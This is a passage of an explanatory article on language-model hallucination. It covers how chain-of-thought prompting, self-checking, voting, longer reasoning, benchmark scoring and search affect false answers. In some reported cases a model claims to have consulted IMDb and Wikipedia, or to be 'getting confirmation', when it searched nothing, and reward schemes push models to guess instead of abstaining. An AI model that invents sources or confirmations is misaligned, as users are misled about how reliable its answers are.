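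When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", models were about 7 points less likely to choose it after training that rewarded the false fact. Choosing a false fact from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures don't show how often users would see such errors. But the models also assigned the false statements a higher probability after training, which makes it more plausible that some would appear in ordinary answers.

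### Fewer warning signs

A program that tries to catch hallucinations without looking anything up has to rely on signs of uncertainty. It might check how probable the answer's tokens were, ask the model how sure it is, or draw several answers and see whether they agree. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting often makes these methods less reliable, even as it improves the model's accuracy.

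Their main measure is AUROC. If a detector gives every answer a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on MMLU from 54.6% to 77.4%, but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 0.72 to 0.64. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities when the model answered without written steps, but had about the same probability as answers in general when it wrote the steps out.

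The Utzon example suggests why. Once the model has written "died in 1968" and compared that year with 1973, it is almost certain to answer "no". That answer is highly probable because it fits the trace, even though the trace contains the mistake.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets, using three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If the prompts had no systematic effect, AUROC would fall in about half of the combinations by chance, so the result is a widespread tendency with many exceptions. The tests also covered only fairly small, open models.

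Methods that relied on the model to judge itself degraded most. In one case, the model was asked to name Walter Matthau's first movie. With a step-by-step prompt, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", which it had not consulted. The answer was wrong, but the model's stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Comparing several samples worked better, because a few of them named the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

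### Asking the model to check its work

The simplest remedy is to ask a model to review its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. During the review, the model has the same weights, and its input now includes its earlier answer. In the Utzon example, it would have no other date to check 1968 against.

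*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to reduce the influence of the earlier answer:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions separately, so that the draft doesn't bias the answers.
4. It revises the draft to fit what it found.

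The method reduced hallucinations on several tasks, including closed-book questions. Asking separately makes sense because GPT-4 could reject many of its snowballed claims in a new session. Asking separately should help most when the model has stored the fact and the surrounding text caused the error.

If the model never stored the fact, asking about it separately only produces another guess. That guess can still be useful if it differs from the first. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different dates for the same birthday, so a program that compared them would have had good reason to reject all three.

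More recently, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reported similar limits. Prompting models to verify their own work did not fully stop old errors from causing new ones, and it led reasoning models to overthink. Showing the model less of its earlier output worked better, but this is possible only when later steps don't depend on the omitted output.

Hu, Hu and colleagues had more success by building the check into training. They sampled several solutions to each problem and gave more credit to steps that agreed with the other solutions, especially the correct ones. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers. The method needs no outside source because the model already has the relevant knowledge and only sometimes fails to use it.

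### When every sample makes the same mistake

Comparing samples can't catch an error that appears in all of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested Qwen and Llama models of various sizes on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their mistakes was harder to catch.

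The table shows how well different detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, using Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgment of whether it is right | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
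| The same classifier plus one trained on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The collapse in the third row follows almost by definition, since such a detector has no disagreement to measure when all the samples agree. The second row is more informative because it shows that a model's own judgment also got worse, so asking the model whether it is right doesn't make up for the detector's failure.

Majority voting has the same problem. Suppose a model gives the right year in 40% of samples. The right year will usually win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered over dozens of different years, but it will usually lose if they all name the same year. In that second case, taking more samples makes the wrong year more likely to win. The right year wins about 21% of the time with 15 samples and about 2% of the time with 101.

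Polling different models helps only if their mistakes differ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. If $n$ voters' answers have a correlation of $\gamma$, their vote is about as stable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Stability doesn't guarantee truth, however. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

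How much models' mistakes overlap depends on how one measures it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, which is why adding a second model improved their detector. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two figures are compatible because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions Llama got right, while the 87% counts only models that were wrong, on a multiple-choice test where some agreement would occur by chance.

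On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one. Similarly, *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling brought no consistent gain in accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer, and often amplified shared misconceptions.

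Voting across models does better on reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among 12 candidate solutions from Qwen3-235B. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, their consensus did as well as a judge who knew the answers. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors, but it also finds that the mistakes they share set a minimum error rate. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two models are unlikely to make the same slip. But every model may have learned the same popular misconception or outdated fact from similar training data.

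### Checking against outside evidence

Evidence from outside a model's memory can expose a shared false belief. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has a model draft an answer, check it with a tool such as a search engine, and revise it based on what the tool returns. The procedure resembles chain-of-verification, except that the evidence comes from outside the model's weights. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of models is at risk of unanimously accepting a false claim, and checks only the risky cases against a trusted reference.

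TrapQA gives a sense of how much outside evidence can help a detector. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the scientist questions, detectors based on uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. A detector that could compare the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. The comparison is uneven because the profiles contain the deciding fact, which is also why checking against them works.

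Checking the steps of a trace helps less. Gekhman and colleagues simulated keeping only traces whose facts had all passed the search-based check. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Most wrong answers remained, because a trace can contain only true facts and still end in a wrong answer. The check also required a web search for every fact in every trace, and a system that can run those searches could look up the answer directly.

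## Longer reasoning and the choice between guessing and abstaining

A model that can't look anything up can still avoid giving a false answer by abstaining, but longer reasoning often makes it less likely to abstain. On hard factual questions, several models that declined to answer after a short chain of thought gave a wrong answer after a long one.

### Fourteen models and three ways to think longer

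Zhao and colleagues ran their 14 reasoning models between June 2025 and March 2026 on three sets of questions, with no search or other tools:

- SimpleQA, from which they drew 800 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.
- FACTS Parametric, from which they drew 600 questions on subjects of wide public interest. One reads "highest hockey stadium in india".
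- FRAMES, whose 824 questions often need several facts. One asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

Developers offer different controls over reasoning length, so the researchers used three methods to vary it. Five OpenAI models and xAI's Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. For the other five, all small open models, the researchers used budget forcing. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, a program added "Wait" to make it continue, up to 12 times.

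The researchers instructed most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped it for those two. GPT-4o mini graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In a sample of 300 grades, human annotators disagreed with only two.

Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and scored about the same on all three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points from nearly tripling its reasoning. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort.

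The two Gemini models were the main exception. Their SimpleQA accuracy rose by more than 6 points as the budget went from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then stopped rising. At 256 tokens they often ran out of budget before they finished reasoning, so some of that gain came from letting them finish.

Wrong answers changed much more. The table gives the change in the hallucination ratio (wrong answers as a share of all questions) on SimpleQA as reasoning got longer:

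| Model | Change in hallucination ratio |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

The last model is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Although it improved, it still hallucinated more than some smaller open models in the study.

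### Where the new errors came from

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two lengths of reasoning and selected the questions where only one response was a hallucination. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Its accuracy hardly changed, so few of the extra answers can have been right.

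The exceptions show the same effect in reverse. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering wrongly, it declined to answer 93.1% and answered only 6.9% correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became refusals. Neither model recalled much more than before. They abstained more often, while gpt-oss-20b guessed more often.

It isn't clear why models differ in this way, and Zhao and colleagues leave the causes to future work. One cause may be confirmation bias, where a model invents support for a tentative guess in its reasoning trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash also abstained more at the lower token budget partly because it ran out of tokens. Asked for the amount of a particular bail bond in 2006, it planned a search it couldn't run, hit the 256-token limit and said it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it went on to claim that it was "getting confirmation" and gave a wrong figure.

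The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the length of the reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to answer only when sure, Qwen3-8B's hallucination ratio on SimpleQA went above 90%. It was 30% with the instruction and reasoning of ordinary length. No amount of extra reasoning in the study had as large an effect. Longer reasoning still didn't consistently reduce errors without the instruction, so the main finding doesn't depend on it.

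Sampling many answers and taking a vote worked better than one long chain, though again mostly by producing refusals. With 15 samples instead of one, the hallucination ratio fell by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and 5 for o3-mini, while o3-mini's accuracy stayed the same. On SimpleQA, 74% of the errors that voting removed for GPT-5 mini became refusals, as did 80% of those it removed for o3-mini.

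A plausible explanation is that the vote counts all refusals as one answer but counts different guesses separately. If six of 15 samples are "I don't know" and the other nine give nine different years, "I don't know" wins. Voting can therefore reveal uncertainty that a single chain would not show, except when the model makes the same mistake every time.

### The first few hundred tokens

These results are consistent with the evidence that reasoning helps models recall facts, provided the comparison starts from no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with reasoning switched off or, for GPT-5, set to "minimal", which produced no reasoning tokens in these runs. The table compares four of these models on SimpleQA without reasoning and at the shortest ordinary reasoning setting. Refusals make up the remainder after right and wrong answers.

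| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 15.0% | 82.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 22.1% | 40.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

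GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 reasoning tokens, but with ten times as many, its overall score on SimpleQA stayed about the same. A model seems to find a stored fact fairly early or not at all. If it hasn't stored the fact, the information bound applies however long it reasons. Filler text also stopped helping Gemini 2.5 Flash beyond a certain length.

Qwen3-8B, by contrast, had learned almost none of the answers, so reasoning couldn't raise its accuracy, but it did make the model abstain far more often.

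GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from 82% to 41% with the first 300 tokens of reasoning, then rose by more than 15 points as the reasoning grew to about 3,300 tokens. A researcher who compared only two adjacent settings would therefore conclude that reasoning makes the model either more or less cautious, depending on which two they chose.

The choice of measure can also hide what happened. On FRAMES, switching reasoning on took GPT-5 from 14.6% right and 10.4% wrong to 64.9% right and 15.4% wrong. Here are three ways to describe the change in its errors:

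- As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 10% to 15%.
- As a share of the questions GPT-5 attempted, they fell from 42% to 19%.
- As a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is the Omniscience hallucination rate, they rose from 12% to 44%.

Most users would much prefer the second GPT-5, since its accuracy is 50 percentage points higher. Its Omniscience rate got much worse mainly because it correctly answered most of the questions it had previously refused, which left fewer refusals relative to errors.

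Even when reasoning raises average accuracy, it also makes some correct answers wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking on TriviaQA in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking changed 11.74% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 4 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 10.22% and 6.27%.

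The traces that led the model away from a correct answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". When a model only half remembers a name, such doubts can make it drop the right one. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since a model can also change its answer between two attempts in the same mode.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the benchmarks developers use to measure progress reward guessing. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a model that doesn't know an answer should always guess, as should a student taking an exam graded this way.

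Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being right if it answers, a wrong answer costs $w$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. The expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,w$$

Answering beats declining if this is above zero, which means that

$$p>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

Under ordinary marking, the penalty $w$ for a wrong answer is 0, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it earns an average of 0.003 points, while abstaining earns 0. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

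| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can answer only when it is confident enough. They want this in mainstream benchmarks because a few separate hallucination tests won't change much if every other leaderboard still rewards a confident guess. Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about existing benchmarks. Their own benchmark, AA-Omniscience, gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal.

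Some measures that appear to punish guessing do so only weakly. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect and $n$ declined, it is

$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

Turning a refusal into an attempt adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction, and adds 2 to the top if the attempt is right. If the attempt has probability $p$ of being right, it adds $2p$ to the top on average, so guessing raises the current F-score, $F$, whenever $p$ is greater than $F/2$. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA was around 52%, so it could improve its score with guesses that were right only 27% of the time.

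Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive during training. DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero gave no reward for declining to answer. If a developer used it on factual questions and one of 16 responses happened to guess right, training would favor that guess and give the other 15 the same negative score, whether they were false or said "I don't know".

Even a method designed to reduce hallucination can score abstentions the same as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on groups that mixed responses with and without thinking, so that reasoning that led away from a correct direct answer would score lower than that answer. This made the models more reliable on factual questions. But the reward was +1 for a correct response and −1 for any other, so while the method can teach a model to keep a correct first answer, it can't teach it that declining is better than being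 wrong.

A penalty fixes the incentive but doesn't guarantee good decisions. To apply a 75% threshold, the model needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right, and chain-of-thought prompting often makes wrong answers look more certain. The incentive argument also explains guessing in general better than it explains Zhao and colleagues' results, because the researchers changed the effort setting after training and grading had already happened. A longer trace may give the model's trained habits more opportunity to lead it to answer, but nobody has tested this directly.

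### Whether training to reason harms abstention

If reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, models trained to reason might be worse at abstaining than models without that training. Three results from 2025 suggest that they are.

The broadest evidence comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline or query. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary details. Across the models they compared, training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions.

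In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) made mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by removing information needed for the solution, and found that standard reinforcement learning cut models' refusals by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely recovered the ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. These models were still learning to reason, so the drop in refusals seems to have come from training only on problems that had answers.

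The most widely reported hallucination rates for reasoning models come from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims as well as more false ones. It also expected a smaller model such as o4-mini to know less. Since o1 is also a reasoning model, the figures show that a newer reasoning model can do worse than an older one. They provide little evidence that reasoning itself causes hallucination, though people often cite them for that claim.

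In Zhao and colleagues' tests, by contrast, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B declined many more SimpleQA questions with reasoning switched on. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the comparison measures the effect of using reasoning, not of the training behind it. A model could become less cautious through training and still be more cautious when it reasons than when it doesn't.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, surveyed 312 papers and company reports and asked a stricter question. Has any study shown that one specified change makes a model better at reasoning and less reliable about facts? If $\Delta R$ is the change in reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, the study would have to show that

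$$\Delta R>\delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F<-\delta_F$$

where the two $\delta$ terms are the smallest differences worth caring about, chosen in advance. It would also have to hold everything else fixed, including the starting model, the test questions and the grader. The researchers examined 58 sources in detail, some of them from outside the original 312, and none met the standard. Dropping the requirements about margins and statistical uncertainty didn't change the result.

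The studies fell short for different reasons. Some had no separate measure of reasoning ability, and one grouped traces by whether they contained false facts but didn't insert any itself. Others compared whole systems, which can't isolate the effect of reasoning because developers usually change the data, the rewards and the training method together when they train a reasoning model. Yu and colleagues discuss one comparison of 12 pairs of systems. In it, all four models that learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions, while all three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA. If training to reason were harmful in itself, the first four should also have got worse.

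The survey doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless, and Yu and colleagues say explicitly that a missing demonstration of harm isn't evidence of no harm. Their standard also concerns factual reliability, whereas AbstentionBench measures refusals on questions that have no good answer, as do Song and colleagues. A model could get worse at spotting flawed questions without losing any factual knowledge.

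Yu and colleagues consider the evidence for the narrower idea, that rewards push models toward answering, reasonably good but incomplete. They want an experiment that trains several copies of one model on the same data, randomly varies only the reward, and counts false answers, useful answers and needless refusals on the same questions. Until someone runs it, the best-supported reading is that a reward that never favors "I don't know" makes models say it less often. Song and colleagues' remedy suggests that developers can correct this fault in the reward without giving up reasoning.

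### Closed-book scores in late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis keeps AA-Omniscience up to date. The test's score, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored barely above zero.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. Models answer its 3,000 private questions without tools. The change lowered net scores by 2 points on average.

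The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and its report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the others.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Omniscience hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |
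| Claude Opus 5.5, max | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | ≈2% | 4% | 46 |

A net score of 67 is a large improvement in a year, and the new questions can't explain it because they made the test slightly harder. The leading models have improved in different ways. Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of abstaining. The two Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly but usually abstain when they don't have the right answer.

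Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4%, rounded to a whole number, but only for the medium effort setting. At high effort the rate is 11%. Both rates are percentages of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. At high effort, Carbon answers about one question in 20 wrongly.

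A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it probably can't answer many of these questions and gets its low rate by declining most of them.

The rates also depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for that model on the older questions. On version 1.1, its rate is 4% and its accuracy is almost the same.

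More effort affects current models differently. Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high effort, much as some older models guessed more after thinking longer. Fable 5.2 does better. Between its high and maximum settings, accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 67, so wrong answers stay at about 12% or 13% of all questions. The gain is small, as it was for most of the models in Zhao and colleagues' study.

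Models still do worse at recall than at reasoning. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions that models answer without tools, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra got 78% of the reasoning questions right but 50% of the knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge.

The best model for closed-book questions depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty equals the credit for a right answer, as in the net score, Fable 5.2 is easily the best. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty is about three times the credit. Fable is the better choice for a pub quiz, but someone checking a drug dose might well prefer Carbon because it abstains more often.

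## Reasoning alone compared with reasoning that can search

A model that can search can base its later steps on text it finds instead of guessing or abstaining. Search has improved on reasoning alone in most comparisons, but not all. In an early test on multi-hop questions, a model that could search Wikipedia scored slightly lower than the same model reasoning without search.

### Thought, action and observation

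Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between reasoning and searching. The prompt contains worked examples made of three kinds of text. A thought is an ordinary step in a chain of thought, an action is a command that a program carries out, and an observation is the text the program returns. The model had three commands:

- "Search" returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given title, or five similar titles if there is no such page.
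- "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like the find function in a browser.
- "Finish" submits an answer.

One question from HotpotQA asks what device, aside from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally designed to interact with. The model handled it like this:

1. It wrote that it needed to find the program and searched for "Apple Remote".
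2. The returned text named a media program called Front Row.
3. The model searched for "Front Row", but no page had that title. The list of similar titles included "Front Row (software)".
4. It searched for that title and read that the keyboard's function keys can also control Front Row.
5. It submitted "keyboard function keys", which is correct.

With chain-of-thought prompting alone, the model wrote that the remote was designed for Apple TV, then listed the iPhone, iPad and iPod Touch, which can control an Apple TV. This answer follows from a false first step, as in the example about Utzon's death. When the model could search but wrote no thoughts, it found the right pages and then answered "yes".

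Thoughts and actions affect the model's input differently. Let $c_t$ be everything in the input at step $t$. A thought $\hat a_t$ only adds itself, while an action $a_t$ also brings back an observation $o_{t+1}$:

$$c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat a_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad c_{t+1}=(c_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$$

When a model can search, only the search results can contain a fact that was in neither its weights nor the prompt. Its reasoning helps it decide what to search for, pick out the relevant sentence and try another search when one fails. In self-ask, a search engine can answer the model's follow-up questions, whereas a model using ReAct reads the passages itself.

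IRCoT, a method Trivedi and colleagues proposed the same year, automates the searches. After the model writes a sentence of its chain of thought, a program uses that sentence as the next search query and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model doesn't have to write search commands, but a false sentence can cause the next search to return irrelevant passages.

### Scores with and without Wikipedia

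Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA and on FEVER, where the model has to say whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. They gave the model no passages in either test. They used PaLM 540B without further training and wrote six example solutions by hand for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

The prompts for the other methods were these same examples with parts deleted, so all the methods shared the same example questions. Removing the actions and observations left a chain of thought, removing the thoughts left only searches, and removing all three left direct answers.

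| Method | HotpotQA (exact matches) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Vote among 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Search without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct first, then the vote if it fails | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote first, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2% | 64.6% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning alone made almost no difference on HotpotQA or FEVER. ReAct beat a single chain of thought by 4.6 points on FEVER but lost to it by 2 points on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues attribute the gain on FEVER to the small differences between its true and false claims, which make accurate facts especially important.

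A majority vote among 21 chains of thought, without search, came within half a point of ReAct on FEVER and scored well above it on HotpotQA. Sampling the model's memory more thoroughly could therefore provide some of the same benefit as search. All of these methods scored far below systems trained specifically for the datasets, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

The search tool was weak even for 2022, because the model usually had to know the exact title of a page and then saw only a small part of it. The researchers deliberately limited the tool so that the model would have to reason about what to look up, as a person using Wikipedia would. The scores are a poor guide to what the same model could have done with a better search engine.

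### Different errors, similar scores

To find out why ReAct did worse than chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, the researchers sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method and labeled them by hand. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none of the failures with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's, and searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's.

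These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often each problem occurred. Multiplying them by the share of questions each method missed gives a rough breakdown of all the questions:

| Outcome on HotpotQA | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a sound trace | 25% | 26% |
| Correct, with something hallucinated in the trace | 4% | 2% |
| Correct, but worded differently from the reference answer | 20% | 21% |
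| Wrong because of a hallucination | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong because of a reasoning error | 11% | 34% |
| Wrong because the search found nothing useful | – | 17% |

ReAct removed hallucinations that had made about 40% of the answers wrong, but it added reasoning and search errors on about as many questions. Many of these may have been the same questions, though this is only a guess because the researchers didn't match the failures question by question. For example, PaLM might give a made-up name for a building's designer when answering without search, and search for the wrong page when using ReAct.

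In one common reasoning error, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues also suspect that the fixed order of thought, action and observation left the model less freedom to plan. When a search returned nothing useful, the model often had trouble recovering.

The table also shows that ReAct scored 2 points below chain-of-thought prompting on exact matches, but the two are about even if only correct answers with sound reasoning traces count. Some of HotpotQA's reference answers were also out of date, so a model that looked up the current answer could be marked wrong.

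The finding that none of ReAct's failures involved hallucination comes from a sample of only 50 failures. If hallucination had caused 6% of all its failures, a sample of that size would still include no such cases about 5% of the time. Hallucinations also appeared in 6% of the ReAct traces that led to a correct answer.

Still, the errors that ReAct introduced are easier to notice. A program can detect an empty search result or a model that repeats itself, but an invented fact in a chain of thought looks just like a recalled one.

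### Combining memory and search

Yao and colleagues used signs of failure to decide when to switch between ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting. In one version, the model starts with ReAct and falls back on a vote among several chains of thought if it hasn't answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Longer limits didn't help, and only 0.84% of correct answers on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER took that many steps.

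The other version begins with the vote, and if the most common answer appears in fewer than half the chains, the model starts again with ReAct. With 21 chains, the model searches unless an answer gets at least 11 votes.

Of the two ways to combine ReAct with a vote among reasoning chains, starting with ReAct worked better on HotpotQA and starting with the vote worked better on FEVER. The better version beat the vote alone by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. Both versions needed only three to five chains to match the vote alone with 21.

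The second version can't correct a self-consistent error, because the program never searches when all the chains agree. An outdated fact is likely to cause this kind of error, since the model has stored one clear answer and tends to repeat it in every chain.

The researchers also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 successful solutions. ReAct did worse than the other three basic methods on these models with prompting alone, but did best after fine-tuning. Using ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM 540B. Much of ReAct's early disadvantage therefore seems to have come from the difficulty of learning its format from a few examples in a prompt.

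### Extra computation with a search tool

Search now greatly improves accuracy on short questions with a single, well-documented answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. In Zhao and colleagues' closed-book tests, GPT-5 answered about 41% of a sample of the same questions correctly. The prompts differed, and the closed-book one encouraged the model to abstain, but it declined too few questions for that to explain the whole gap. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so a model with search has little room to improve on this test.

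BrowseComp-Plus is much harder because its questions require information that is hard to find and must be pieced together. Zhao and colleagues used it to test whether GPT-5 mini benefits from more computation when it has a search tool. The next table shows the right and wrong answers with search. The remainder are refusals.

| GPT-5 mini with search | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computation | 41.2% | 16.6% | 42.2% |
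| More computation | 53.0% | 8.0% | 39.0% |

With more computation, the model answered slightly more questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 71% to 87%.

Without search, the model's accuracy stayed the same when it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its hallucination ratio rose by more than 10 points. The additional wrong answers must therefore have replaced refusals. More computation made the model answer more often in both settings, but improved its accuracy only with search.

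This fits the distinction between compute-limited and information-limited questions, because a model with search can use extra computation to look for new evidence, compare documents and reject candidate answers that don't fit the evidence.

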